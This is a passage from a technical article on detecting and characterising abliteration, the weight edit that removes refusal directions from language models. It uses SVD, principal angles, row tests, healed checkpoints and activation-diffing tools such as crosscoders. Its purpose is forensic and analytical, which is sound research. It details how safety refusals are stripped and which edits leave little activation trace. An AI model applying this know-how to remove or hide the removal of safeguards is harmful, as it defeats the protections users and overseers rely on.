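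Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, measured separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusals of criminal requests, of incomplete questions and of requests that treat the model as human. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Adding any of them still made the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests, though the style of the refusal differed. Because the refusal rates were all so high, this test can't separate the directions' effects very well, and the removal results are more informative.

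When Joad and colleagues removed the directions one at a time, each removal reversed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals on a combined set of prompts. Removing a single direction measured on a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 81%. They also found that removing the safety direction largely eliminated safety refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the low figures unless the combined set contained few safety refusals. But the mixed direction is the best evidence for the single-direction view, because it shows that one vector can remove most refusals if the prompts used to measure it are broad enough, and the weight edit it produces still has rank one.

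The two positions are compatible because a model can have many directions that affect refusal, and one of them can still be enough to change its behaviour.

### The answer key for several directions

Let R be a matrix whose columns are k perpendicular unit vectors, r₁ to r_k. Removing all of them from a stream vector x leaves x − R(Rᵀx), and the corresponding full-strength weight edit is

ΔW = −R(RᵀW).

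Everything in this part follows from that formula. ΔW has rank k unless the matrix writes nothing along some combination of the directions. Everything the edit subtracts lies in the span of r₁ to r_k.

A weight comparison can recover this space exactly, but it can't recover the individual vectors. If Q is any k × k rotation or reflection, the columns of RQ are another set of perpendicular unit vectors for the same space, and

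(RQ)(RQ)ᵀ = RQQᵀRᵀ = RRᵀ.

Removing a different orthonormal basis of the same subspace gives exactly the same edited matrix, so two editors could publish different lists of directions and upload identical models. The unknown sign of a single direction is the simplest case, since r and −r are the only unit vectors in a one-dimensional space.

W determines which vectors SVD returns. The first, u₁, is the direction within the removed space along which W wrote most. The next is the direction along which W wrote most among those perpendicular to u₁, and so on. These vectors match the editor's only in special cases, such as when the rows r₁ᵀW to r_kᵀW are perpendicular to one another and have different lengths.

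Each matrix writes differently, so SVD mixes the directions differently in each one. A tester who compared only u₁ across the model might conclude that the editor had removed a separate direction from every matrix. Placing all the differences side by side in one wide matrix prevents this mistake, because that matrix has rank k if the editor removed the same k directions everywhere. With one direction per layer, as in the Gemma 3 27B edit, its rank can be as high as the number of layers.

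The row test also extends to several directions, where it requires the row vectors v₁ to v_k to span the same space as Wᵀu₁ to Wᵀu_k. Projections pass, including those with unequal strengths, and all other edits fail, even if their rank is low.

### A two-direction example

Take r₁ = (1, 0, 0), r₂ = (0, 1, 0) and

W = [[8, −3], [6, 4], [1, 2]].

Removing both directions at full strength sets the first two rows to zero, so

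ΔW = [[−8, 3], [−6, −4], [0, 0]].

The two columns of ΔW are perpendicular, because (−8)(3) + (−6)(−4) = 0, which means that the SVD can be read straight from them. The first column has length 10 and the second has length 5. Up to sign, SVD therefore returns

u₁ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) with σ₁ = 10, and u₂ = (−0.6, 0.8, 0) with σ₂ = 5.

Both u₁ and u₂ are mixtures of r₁ and r₂, the directions that the editor chose. Because u₁ and u₂ span exactly the plane that the editor removed, the tool has made no error. But comparing u₁ with r₁, and u₂ with r₂, gives a cosine of 0.8 each time, which looks like a mediocre recovery.

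The top-direction share is 100/125, or 80%. If W had written equally strongly in all directions, the share would have been 50% here, or 1/k with k directions. A low share can therefore be the correct result for a perfectly regular edit.

### Scoring with principal angles

Principal angles compare two spaces regardless of which vectors are chosen to describe them. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one space and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on, giving as many angles as the smaller space has dimensions. If U holds the recovered vectors as columns, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of UᵀR.

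In the example,

UᵀR = [[0.8, 0.6], [−0.6, 0.8]].

This is a rotation, so both singular values are 1 and both angles are zero. If a tool instead returned the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), the cosines would be 1 and 0.6. The angles would then be 0° and 53°, meaning the tool had found one dimension of the edit and missed much of the other.

The tester should report the number of dimensions along with the angles. A tool that returned only u₁ would have a single principal angle of zero, even though it had found only half of the edit. Returning too many dimensions can also inflate the score. The typical cosine between a fixed vector and its closest match in a random k-dimensional subspace is about √(k/d), where d is the width of the residual stream. At a width of 3,840, this is 0.036 for five dimensions and 0.32 for 400.

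Counting the dimensions should be easy if the editor saved an exact projection. In a square matrix of width 3,840, rounding to BF16 should produce singular values at most about 1/300 as large as the one produced by removing a typical direction. Even removing a direction at 2% strength would produce a singular value clearly larger than those from rounding.

The top-direction share is a much worse guide to the number of directions removed. Suppose an editor removes four directions from a matrix that writes evenly across them, with each removal at 30% of the strength of the one before. The largest part of ΔW then carries 91% of its squared size. Abliterlitics measures effective rank as the number of parts needed to reach 90%, so it would give this edit an effective rank of 1.

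### Unequal strengths and overlapping directions

Unequal strengths make the individual directions recoverable after all. If the editor removes direction rᵢ at strength λᵢ, each one satisfies the same relation as in a single-direction edit:

rᵢᵀΔW = −λᵢ(rᵢᵀW).

When the strengths are all equal, every mixture of the directions satisfies it too. When they differ, mixtures of directions with different strengths fail.

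In the example, suppose the editor removes r₁ at strength 1 and r₂ at strength 0.5. The first two rows of ΔW become (−8, 3) and (−3, −2), which are −1 and −0.5 times the original rows. Along the mixture (0.8, 0.6, 0), the original matrix's component is (10, 0) and the difference is (−8.2, 1.2), which isn't a multiple of (10, 0). Only r₁ and r₂ pass the test, up to sign.

To find such directions in a real model, the tester solves

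UᵀΔW = −M(UᵀW)

for the small k × k matrix M. The eigenvalues of M are the strengths, and multiplying U by its eigenvectors gives the directions. If two strengths are nearly equal, rounding can blur the corresponding directions together, and the tester should score only the plane they span.

Young's map-based edits use four directions per layer, each applied at a fixed fraction of the previous one's strength. Young first made the directions perpendicular by keeping the first and subtracting from each later one its overlap with those before it. Even a perfect recovery would therefore return the perpendicular vectors rather than the original map directions. Only the first would be unchanged by this step, and Young had already removed the harmless component from it. The edits also restore row lengths, so the tester would have to correct for that before solving for M, and the result would be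 approximate.

Piras and colleagues removed overlapping directions one after another without making them perpendicular, which doesn't remove the whole space they span. If two directions have a cosine of 0.6, removing r₂ and then r₁ can leave up to 60% of the length of a vector in their plane, because the second removal puts back some of r₂. In a running model, further removals at later layers quickly shrink what is left. A single pass written into the weights would have no such later correction. SVD would still return the right plane, but the edited matrix would still write to it, and a tester who expected ΔW = −R(RᵀW) would find a mismatch.

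*Gabliteration* (Gülmez, 2025) uses a softened projection that also keeps the space intact. It adds a penalty p for numerical stability, which multiplies the edit along each axis of the space by s²/(s² + p), where s is the corresponding singular value of R. In Gülmez's example, the smallest s is about 5 and p is 0.1, so the penalty weakens the edit by at most 0.4%. But Gülmez takes the directions from an SVD, which normally returns perpendicular vectors of length one. Every s would then be 1, and the same penalty would weaken the whole edit by 9%. If a tester recovers a strength of 0.91 from a nominally full-strength edit, the penalty might be the cause.

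### Edits with no direction to recover

Arbitrary Rank Ablation (ARA), which Abliterlitics lists as the method for llmfan46's edit of Gemma 4 12B, edits a model's matrices without starting from a direction. As Young describes it, the program fits a limited-rank update to each matrix separately. The update is meant to leave the matrix's outputs on harmless prompts unchanged while moving its outputs on harmful prompts towards the harmless ones.

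The row test should generally fail because the program fits the update instead of projecting anything out. The column spaces may differ between matrices because the program solves for each matrix separately. The usual limit of 50 on the rank is a maximum, and llmfan46's edit was close to rank one, so a tester can't identify the method by looking for 50 large singular values.

Even the complete settings of an ARA edit don't fully determine the resulting update. Young saved the settings of each chosen edit and fitted the updates again when exporting the model. Models refitted on a different type of graphics card drifted further from the original search results than those refitted on the same card. The only reliable answer key for an ARA edit is therefore the fitted update itself, or the edited weights.

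| Edit | Rank of ΔW in one matrix | What a weight comparison can recover |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 1 | The direction, up to sign |
| One direction per layer | 1 | Each layer's direction, up to sign |
| k perpendicular directions, equal strengths | k | The space they span |
| k perpendicular directions, all strengths different | k | The space and each direction, up to sign |
| ARA | Up to the cap, usually 50 | The update, with no refusal direction to compare it with |

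The table assumes exact edits with no restoring of row lengths.

### Recovering the edit is not the same as explaining refusal

A tool can recover an edit correctly even if the edit did not remove all of refusal. Concept cones affect only how completely the edit removes refusal. If an editor removes r from a model with a five-dimensional cone, the edited model may still refuse through the other directions, but a tool that returns r has correctly identified the edit.

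The opposite error, accepting the wrong vector, is easier to miss. Suppose a tool returns a vector different from the one the editor removed, and the tester checks it by removing it from the original model. In a model with a cone of refusal directions, removing any direction in the cone reduces refusals, so this check shows only that the vector is a refusal direction. To show that it is the direction removed in this edit, the tester has to compare it with ΔW or with the editor's file.

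Two valid abliterations of one model can therefore have different correct answers. Suppose b₁ and b₂ are edges of the same cone, and one editor removes b₁ while another removes b₂. Both edited models would refuse less, but the vectors are perpendicular, so the cosine between the two weight differences is exactly zero. This may explain the near-zero similarity between the Gemma 4 12B edits, although nobody has published a cone for that model. Edges are the extreme case. By calculation, two directions drawn at random from a five-dimensional cone have an average cosine of about 0.70, which gives an average cosine of about 0.52 between the edits if the matrices write evenly in all directions.

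Each upload therefore needs its own key. For an edit with several directions, the key should list every vector used, with its strength and its place in the order of removal.

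## Abliterated models that were trained again

Healing is further training of an abliterated model to repair abilities that the edit damaged. It complicates the answer key, because the difference between the original and the healed model now has two parts:

ΔW = E + U,

where E is the abliteration and U is everything the later training changed. The key predicts only E. Nobody can calculate U without repeating the training, even when the trainer publishes the data and settings.

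### An early healed model

Maxime Labonne describes an early example in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (2024), a Hugging Face article. Labonne abliterated Daredevil-8B, a merged Llama 3 8B model, and found that it then scored lower on every benchmark. To repair the damage, Labonne trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers, one marked as better. This recovered most of the loss, though not on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The Hugging Face model card for the repaired version, *NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated*, gives scores for the original, abliterated and repaired models.

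| Stage | Average of four test suites | AGIEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.87 | 44.13 | 59.05 |
| Abliterated | 55.06 | 43.29 | 57.47 |
| Healed | 55.87 | 43.73 | 59.36 |

The average score returned to exactly its original value, but the score on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, recovered about half of its loss, and the TruthfulQA score ended higher than it started. The matching averages therefore don't mean that the training reversed the edit.

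Labonne trained the model through a rank-64 adapter on every linear layer. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. Before rounding, ΔW therefore has rank at most 65 in the writing matrices and at most 64 in the matrices that abliteration did not change.

The embedding should be even cleaner. Labonne's edit changed it, but adapters on linear layers normally leave it unchanged. If they did so here, the difference in the embedding comes only from the abliteration, and a tester can read r from it and look for the same vector in the other matrices.

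### How much training the direction survives

We can derive the largest singular values of the edit and the later training update for a square matrix W of width d, with all sizes measured relative to W. From the answer key, a full-strength edit has one nonzero singular value, about 1/√d. If a training update of size ε has no structure, like a matrix of independent random numbers, it spreads over all d directions and its largest singular value is about 2ε/√d.

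The edit's singular value is therefore 1/(2ε) times the largest one that the update produces, whatever the width. The top-direction share does depend on the width:

share ≈ (1/d) / (1/d + ε²) = 1/(1 + dε²).

At a width of 3,840 and an ε of 0.05, the share is 1/10.6, or about 9%. A tester who required 90% would reject this matrix, although the edit is ten times above the noise. The share is low because the edit is measured against all 3,840 noise directions combined, whereas SVD only has to distinguish the edit from the largest of them to find it.

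Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved how well SVD does this in the limit of large matrices. For a square matrix of Gaussian noise plus a rank-one part of size θ, scaled so that the largest singular value of the noise is 2, SVD can find the rank-one part only if θ is above 1. When it is, the squared cosine between the recovered vector and the true one is 1 − 1/θ². Here θ is 1/ε, so the cosine is √(1 − ε²). The table applies this formula to a width of 3,840.

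| Relative size of the update, ε | Top-direction share | Largest singular value ÷ largest from noise alone | Cosine between u₁ and r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 72% | 50 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 9% | 10 | 0.999 |
| 0.10 | 3% | 5 | 0.995 |
| 0.50 | 0.2% | 1.25 | 0.87 |
| 1.00 | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |

Unstructured training would have to change the matrix by about its own size before the direction disappeared. For an edit of strength λ, the same results hold with ε replaced by ε/λ, so a half-strength edit disappears at ε = 0.5.

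### When the training update is concentrated

Training updates do have structure, and an adapter forces them into a few directions. Suppose the update has rank k and spreads its size evenly over those k directions. Each singular value is then ε/√k, which reaches the edit's 1/√d when

ε = √(k/d).

For a rank of 16 and a width of 3,840, that happens at an ε of about 0.065. If the update is uneven, it happens at a smaller ε. For example, an ε of 0.023 would be enough if one direction carried half of the update's squared size.

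Beyond that point, u₁ may come from the later training instead of the abliteration. Near that point, SVD can return mixtures of the two, because small overlaps between parts of similar size determine how it separates them. The top-direction share doesn't show whether u₁ comes from the abliteration, since the share can be low when the edit is intact, and the training can also produce a high share.

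The row test works much better, because training should not produce row vectors that align with those of the original matrix. With an unstructured update of 0.05, the cosine between rᵀΔW and rᵀW would still be about 0.999, up to sign. For a training direction u, the cosine between uᵀΔW and uᵀW should be near chance.

If SVD has mixed the directions, the tester can keep the 20 or so largest and solve for the matrix M by least squares, as for an edit with several directions. M should have an eigenvalue close to the abliteration's strength, which is 1 for full removal. Sixteen training directions with unrelated row vectors would give eigenvalues below about 0.1.

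Combining the differences from many matrices also helps, provided that the editor used one direction throughout. The theorem covers rectangular matrices, so it applies to differences placed side by side. With 100 square matrices and an unstructured ε of 1, r can't be detected from a single matrix, but the combined matrix would still give a direction whose cosine with r is 0.99. But training can also push many layers towards a common output, so a shared column vector should pass the row test before anyone attributes it to abliteration.

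### Separating the parts with the checkpoint in between

Labonne also published the model from before the healing, *Daredevil 8B abliterated*, on Hugging Face. With three checkpoints, a tester can get each part by subtraction:

- abliterated minus original gives E
- healed minus abliterated gives U
- healed minus original gives E + U.

This gives a diffing tool two tests of increasing difficulty. The first compares the original and abliterated models, where the answer is simple. The second compares the original and healed models, where the tool has to find the same r under the training update. The tester can judge how hard the second test is from the sizes of E and U, without guessing ε.

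The tester should first check that the healing started from the published checkpoint. The healed model's card lists that checkpoint as the parent, but omits the "B" from its name. If the files match and Labonne merged the adapter into the 16-bit weights, U should have at most 64 singular values above the rounding noise in each matrix. An additional large singular value that passes the row test would suggest that the training started from a different abliteration.

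### Testing whether training wrote the direction back

Healing could undo the edit by training the matrices to write along r again. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*. They built refusal ablation into the weights of five chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, at full strength in three and at strengths that varied by layer in two, and then trained every weight. They had the direction and all three checkpoints of each model, so they could measure both the behaviour and the weights.

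Their first measure, the recovery ratio ρ, uses the length of rᵀW, which is how much a matrix writes along r:

ρ = (healed length − abliterated length) / (original length − abliterated length).

A value of 0 means the matrix writes no more along r than it did just after the edit, and 1 means the full amount has returned. Glass and colleagues found a mean of 0.004, and no run exceeded 0.02.

A nonzero ρ doesn't prove that the training reversed the edit. After a full-strength edit the abliterated length is zero, so any change the training makes along r raises ρ, even if the matrix now writes along r in response to quite different internal activity from before the edit. An unstructured update of relative size ε would give a ρ of about ε without restoring anything.

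The second measure, the reversal fraction, depends on the pattern of the update as well as the amount. It is −⟨U, E⟩/‖E‖², where ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖E‖² is the sum of E's squared entries. An update that exactly cancels the edit scores 1. For a full-strength edit, the reversal fraction is algebraically equal to ρ times the cosine between the row that training added along r and the row that the edit removed. Glass and colleagues measured a mean cosine of 0.071 and a reversal fraction of at most 0.79%.

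That cosine is several times the chance level for a row of 4,096 entries, so the training moved the weights slightly towards the old pattern. It also changed the matrices 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along random ones, but it restored almost none of what the edit had removed.

The models' behaviour changed much more. On 100 harmful prompts, the average refusal rate fell from 90% to 6% after the edit. It then rose to 61% after supervised fine-tuning on general instruction data, about 0.1% of which was refusals. After reinforcement learning on a different dataset, it was only 7%. The data and settings also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the training method.

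SOLAR-10.7B refused 60% of the prompts originally, 4% after abliteration and 62% after fine-tuning. A tool that only counted refusals would find almost no difference between the first and last versions, while a weight comparison should still find the abliteration nearly intact. Both results would be correct, so a tester who took the returning refusals as proof that the edit was gone would wrongly mark the weight comparison as a failure.

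It's unclear how the refusals returned. Glass and colleagues suggest that the models routed around the edit, but they didn't trace the new route or check whether the old direction still controls refusal. They also tested only full-parameter training. They expect the edit to last under adapters too, because adapters are less able to disturb it, but this hasn't been tested with Labonne's kind of healing.

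Their figures give a rough idea of a realistic ε. In the fully edited models, ρ is the size of the update along r relative to what the matrix originally wrote there, so a ρ below 0.02 means training changed this part by less than 2%. Since training changed other directions less, the whole update was probably also below 2%. By that estimate, the 5% in the derivation is pessimistic for about a thousand steps of ordinary fine-tuning, although a longer or more aggressive run could exceed it.

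### The Deckard models

Four of the Gemma 4 E4B uploads that Abliterlitics examined have changes in the same 294 matrices. Two of them, deckard and deckard-expresso, are abliterations that their maker then fine-tuned for role-play. The other two are ordinary fine-tunes, one trained on reasoning from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other on 2,300 worked answers from Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus.

Refusal counts distinguish the two pairs of models, although the lists of changed matrices don't. The Deckard models refused 18 and 21 of 400 harmful requests, compared with 262 and 240 for the ordinary fine-tunes and 277 for the original. But fine-tuning can also reduce refusals, so these counts don't prove that the weights contain a projection. A tester would have to run the row test on the 84 attention output and MLP down-projection matrices to show that. The test may succeed on only some of them,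 because Heretic, which was used for the abliteration, often leaves layers unedited.

The documentation offers little help. In FriendliAI's copy of the card for *gemma 4 E4B it The DECKARD V3 Expresso HERETIC UNCENSORED Thinking*, the maker says the model was "Heretic'ed" and then fine-tuned at 16-bit precision on five private datasets. The card doesn't name the abliterated checkpoint. It also can't be used to estimate ε, because it describes "SUPER STRONG/ MUCH DEEPER tuning" near the top but calls the tuning level "moderate" further down.

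The missing checkpoint may still be public, so a tester could compare a Deckard difference with the edit in each published Heretic abliteration of the same original. If one of them was the parent, and U is unrelated to E, the cosine between the two differences in an edited matrix should be the square root of the edit's share of the total squared size. In the example with a 9% share, that is about 0.31. Two unrelated differences of that size would have a cosine of around 0.0003, so a true parent would be easy to identify. Subtracting the parent from the Deckard model would then leave only the changes made by training.

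Comparing the two Deckard models is less reliable. If they started from the same abliteration, E would appear in both differences. But they may also share training data, and similar data can produce similar updates, so any common direction would still have to pass the row test.

The undocumented part also affects what an output-based tool should report. On GSM8K, deckard-expresso scored 60.4% when Abliterlitics required the standard answer format and 81.0% when it accepted any final number. For the plain abliterations, the two scores differed by less than 1.5 points. A tool that reported badly formatted answers would have found a real difference, but the fine-tuning probably caused it.

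### Adapters trained from an abliterated teacher

A model can also learn an abliterated model's behaviour through training, without inheriting its weight edit. The Abliterlitics comparison of Gemma 4 12B models includes two adapters by the Hugging Face user Ilya626. During training, the student model wrote its own answers, and a teacher with refusals removed by Heretic corrected the student's next-token probabilities. The student was never abliterated. This procedure doesn't constrain the student's weight difference to a projection, so the row test should fail even though the upload's name includes "Heretic".

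Each adapter changes 211 matrices and has rank two, so SVD should find two nonzero singular values per matrix. But Abliterlitics compared uploaded merged models. The maker had added the adapter to the original weights and saved the sum in BF16.

| Merged adapter | Relative edit | Share of the two largest directions | Second singular value ÷ third, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 0.00051 | 63.0% | 2.18 |
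| Smoothed | 0.00086 | 76.7% | 3.44 |

Without rounding, the two largest directions would hold 100% of the squared difference and the third singular value would be zero. Instead, Abliterlitics found that the third through twentieth singular values were about equal and above zero, and that effective ranks were at the toolkit's apparent maximum of 20. This happens because BF16 is coarse, with neighbouring numbers differing by up to 0.78%. The intended changes were roughly a tenth of one step between neighbouring numbers, so most weights rounded back to their original values. The rest changed by whole steps, which spread part of the difference over many directions.

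These edits can be smaller than the 0.17% rounding noise that the BF16 calculation gave for ordinary abliterations, because that figure applies when an edit changes most weights. A tiny edit leaves most weights exactly as they were, so those weights add nothing to the difference.

The shares of 63% and 77% describe the difference that remained, not how much of the intended update was lost. A calculation suggests that the loss is smaller than the number of unchanged weights implies. If the weights follow a bell curve and the update has a relative size of 0.001, about 78% of them round back to their original values, but the merged model keeps around half of the update's strength along its intended pattern. The surviving changes are mostly in small weights, where BF16 steps are finer. Ilya626 also published the adapters, so a tester can multiply their matrices to recover the intended update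 and measure the loss exactly.

Abliterlitics concludes that the merged models behave almost like the original. Its behaviour tests ran the adapters separately at 32-bit precision, so its refusal counts don't describe the merged files. It recommends merging at 32-bit precision and converting when saving, but converting to BF16 would round the same small changes away. Keeping them requires saving the merged weights at higher precision or distributing the adapter on its own.

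Ordinary abliteration doesn't have this problem. The ten abliterations of the same model have average relative edits of 0.008 to 0.035, about 10 to 70 times those of the merged adapters. An edit of 0.016 moves a typical weight by two to four BF16 steps, so rounding adds a small error but preserves the edit's direction. If an abliterated model was healed only lightly and the trainer merged the healing in BF16, the abliteration survives but much of the healing is lost, and the weights may look almost like those of a plain abliteration.

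## What activation comparisons should show on an abliterated pair

The difference an activation comparison finds on an abliterated pair depends on how strongly the chosen text activates the refusal direction, r, in the original model. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have scored the main activation-based tools (the Activation Difference Lens, crosscoders and difference autoencoders) on an abliterated model and its original, but the edit is simple enough to predict what each tool should return.

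### How the edit changes one activation

Let h be the original model's residual stream vector at some layer and token, and h′ the edited model's vector at the same place in the same text. A complete edit leaves nothing along r in the stream, as Arditi and colleagues proved, so r·h′ = 0 and

h′ − h = −(r·h) r + p,

where p is perpendicular to r. The first term is the direct effect of the edit. The second arises because later layers take in a stream without r and therefore write something different. It is zero at the embedding and will usually grow with depth. To first order, ignoring p, every difference between the two models lies along the same line.

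An edit that covers only some layers removes only what those layers write. huihui-ai's abliteration of Gemma 4 12B changed layers 18 to 23, so a comparison at layer 10 would find no difference. An activation-based tool that reads one layer can therefore miss an edit made entirely in later layers.

In models that normalise the output of each writing matrix, such as Gemma 2 and Gemma 4, the normalisation gains scale the component that the edit removes. Each edited matrix therefore shifts the residual stream along Gr instead of r, where G is the diagonal matrix of that step's gains. A weight comparison could return r and an activation comparison Gr, and both would be correct.

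### Averages over ordinary text

Averaging the differences over many texts gives −(r·μ) r plus the average of p, where μ is the original model's mean activation on those texts. The average therefore reveals r only if μ has a component along r.

The direction r will usually be visible in an average over ordinary text. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that typical activations lie far from zero, so a zero component along r is not the neutral level of refusal. Instead of abliteration, they replace the component along r with its average on harmless prompts. In one recurrent model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, setting the component to zero produced gibberish, while setting it to the harmless average produced coherent answers. The harmless average along r in that model must have been far enough from zero for its removal to matter, and the same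 offset would make r easy to see in an average over ordinary text.

Projected abliteration is the exception because the direction it removes, s, is perpendicular to the mean harmless activation. For the harmless prompts the editor used, s·μ is therefore zero at the layer and token position where that mean was measured. The mean difference on such text should nearly vanish, but s still shows clearly in the weights, with a top-direction share near 100%.

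The average signal won't vanish exactly on other text. Suppose the mean activation on ordinary web text has a cosine of 0.95 with the editor's harmless mean. About 31% of its length is then perpendicular to the harmless mean. If that part is unrelated to s, its typical overlap with s at a width of 3,840 is 0.5% of the length of the web-text mean. For an unprojected r with a cosine of 0.5 to the web-text mean, the overlap would be 50%. By this estimate, the projection makes the average signal about 100 times weaker.

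### A worked example

In a three-dimensional example stream, the mean activation is (5, 0, 0) on harmless prompts and (8, 4, 0) on harmful ones. The difference-in-means vector is (3, 4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Removing the difference vector's component along the harmless mean leaves (0, 4, 0), so the projected direction is s = (0, 1, 0). The table shows the first-order effect of removing r or s for two harmless and two harmful prompts.

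| Activations in the original model | Amount along r | Mean difference after removing r | Amount along s | Mean difference after removing s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: (5, 1, 2) and (5, −1, −2) | 3.8 and 2.2 | −3r | 1 and −1 | 0 |
| Harmful: (8, 5, 1) and (8, 3, −1) | 8.8 and 7.2 | −8r | 5 and 3 | −4s |

The average reveals r but not s on harmless prompts, and reveals both, more strongly, on harmful ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one cancels the offset and leaves −5r for the ordinary edit, which is exactly the difference-in-means vector with its sign reversed. This comparison recovers the vector's sign and original length, which a tester can't get from the weights. But a tester who chooses harmful prompts must already suspect that the edit concerns refusal.

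The individual differences are enough to find s without that hint. On the two harmless prompts, removing s changes the activations by (0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). These differences average to zero, but both lie along s, so SVD of the two returns s. In general, the principal direction of the differences depends on the average of (r·h)², which is zero only if no activation has a component along r.

In a real model, p can hide r. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 70 to 99.9% of the variance of middle-layer activations in ten models lay along a single direction, because of a few extremely large values. Suppose this dominant direction carries 99% of the squared size of the activations, and r carries an even share of the remaining 1%, or about 2.6 millionths of the total at a width of 3,840. If the edit indirectly changed the dominant component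 by only 0.2%, the change would contribute about 4 millionths of the total and replace r as the principal direction of the differences.

Dropping the first token often helps, because the extreme values tend to occur there. In Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%. But in Qwen2.5 7B the share stayed at 99.7%, so a tester would have to project that direction out of the differences before looking for r.

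### The Activation Difference Lens

The Activation Difference Lens, introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and takes their middle-layer activations at the first five tokens. It then subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averages the differences over the samples, which gives one vector for each of the five positions.

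The lens then interprets each vector in two ways:

- It converts the vector into a ranked list of tokens. One method, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to the vector directly. The other, Patchscope, inserts the vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token and records which token it predicts.
- It adds a scaled copy of the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers 20 ordinary chat prompts. A search finds the largest scale at which the answers stay coherent.

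The researchers tested the lens on 33 fine-tuned versions of seven models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had been trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Another six were trained to play a game in which they hid a secret word. The last had developed a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

A language model that knew the purpose of the training judged which of the top 20 tokens in each list were relevant. With Patchscope, 20% to 80% of the tokens were relevant at the best position, depending on the model and type of training. In a broader test, an AI agent received the lens's results, could send up to five prompts to both models, and then described what the training had been for. A grader scored each description from 1 to 5, where a score of 2 or more meant the agent had identified the broad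 aim.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

These results say little about abliteration, because the traces came from uniform training data and abliteration involves no training.

On an abliterated pair, the average differences should point along r if the original model's mean component along r is large enough at those five positions. Even then, the lens could miss the connection to refusal because of the sign. If the mean component is positive, the difference points along −r, and adding it to the edited model pushes the model further from refusal. This would have no visible effect on ordinary chat prompts, because the model answers them anyway. If the mean component is negative, the difference points along +r, and adding enough of it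 should make the edited model refuse harmless requests, because abliteration doesn't change the matrices that take r as input. A tester should therefore add the vector with both signs.

The choice of text is also a problem, because the lens uses the start of ordinary web text, whereas editors measure refusal directions at the end of a chat prompt. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that the lens can fail when a change leaves no trace on ordinary text. Projected abliteration should leave almost none, although its purpose is to protect harmless behaviour, not to evade detection.

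The researchers tested a vector's causal effect by replacing the fine-tuned model's component along it with the original model's component and measuring how the fine-tuned model's predictions changed. This test could be adapted to check any vector that the lens recovers from an abliterated pair. If the vector is close to r, making the replacement on harmful prompts should restore at least some refusals.

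### Crosscoders and the refusal features they have found

Crosscoders build on sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximate each activation as a sum of a few of them. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. Each feature has a single activity level, fᵢ, for a given token, but a separate direction in each model. For an abliterated pair, the approximation would be

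h ≈ Σ fᵢaᵢ + b and h′ ≈ Σ fᵢa′ᵢ + b′,

where b and b′ are constant vectors. If aᵢ and a′ᵢ have similar lengths, both models use the feature. If one of them has a length near zero, the feature appears to belong to the other model alone.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) trained crosscoders on layer 13 activations from the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Several features that appeared only in the chat model concerned refusal. One had an activity of 75.8 on a question about building a bomb and zero on a hostile remark about French people. Another had an activity of 47.9 on the remark and zero on the question. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025), adding either feature made the chat model refuse to help with making cheese, citing safety in one case and harmful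 stereotypes in the other.

Crosscoders can find refusal features when chat training has introduced or strengthened refusal. An abliterated pair is different because both models have had the same chat training and the edit has only removed something.

The choice of training text also matters, because 40% of the features exclusive to the chat model were active mainly on the template tokens that separate the user's turn from the model's. A comparison on text without a chat template would miss much of what these features do.

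### False differences and their repair

The original crosscoders limit the number of active features with an L1 penalty, which charges each feature for its activity multiplied by the summed lengths of its two directions. Minder and colleagues showed that this penalty can make shared features look exclusive to one model:

- In complete shrinkage, a feature that matters less in one model has its direction there reduced to zero, even though that model still uses it.
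- In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate features for the two models, because the penalty is the same either way.

They detected these errors by measuring how well each supposedly exclusive feature explained the other model's activations. Most of the 3,176 features that the L1 crosscoder marked as exclusive to the chat model failed this test. To correct the problem, BatchTopK replaces the L1 penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest features, at a fixed average number per token. Nearly all the exclusive features it produced passed. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK crosscoders to avoid the same errors.

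Complete shrinkage would be particularly misleading for a partial-strength abliteration. An edit with λ = 0.65 should leave about 35% of a feature that lies along r, but an L1 crosscoder could shrink that remainder to zero. The edit would then appear to have removed the feature entirely.

An abliterated pair also provides a check for false positives. To first order, the edit adds nothing to the model, so a feature that appears only in the edited version is probably an artefact. This check is most reliable at early layers, where p is still small.

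### What a crosscoder should return for an abliterated pair

The obvious prediction is a refusal feature with a long direction in the original model and none in the edited one. The algebra gives a less tidy answer. If h′ = h − r(r·h), a crosscoder can represent the edited model perfectly by using

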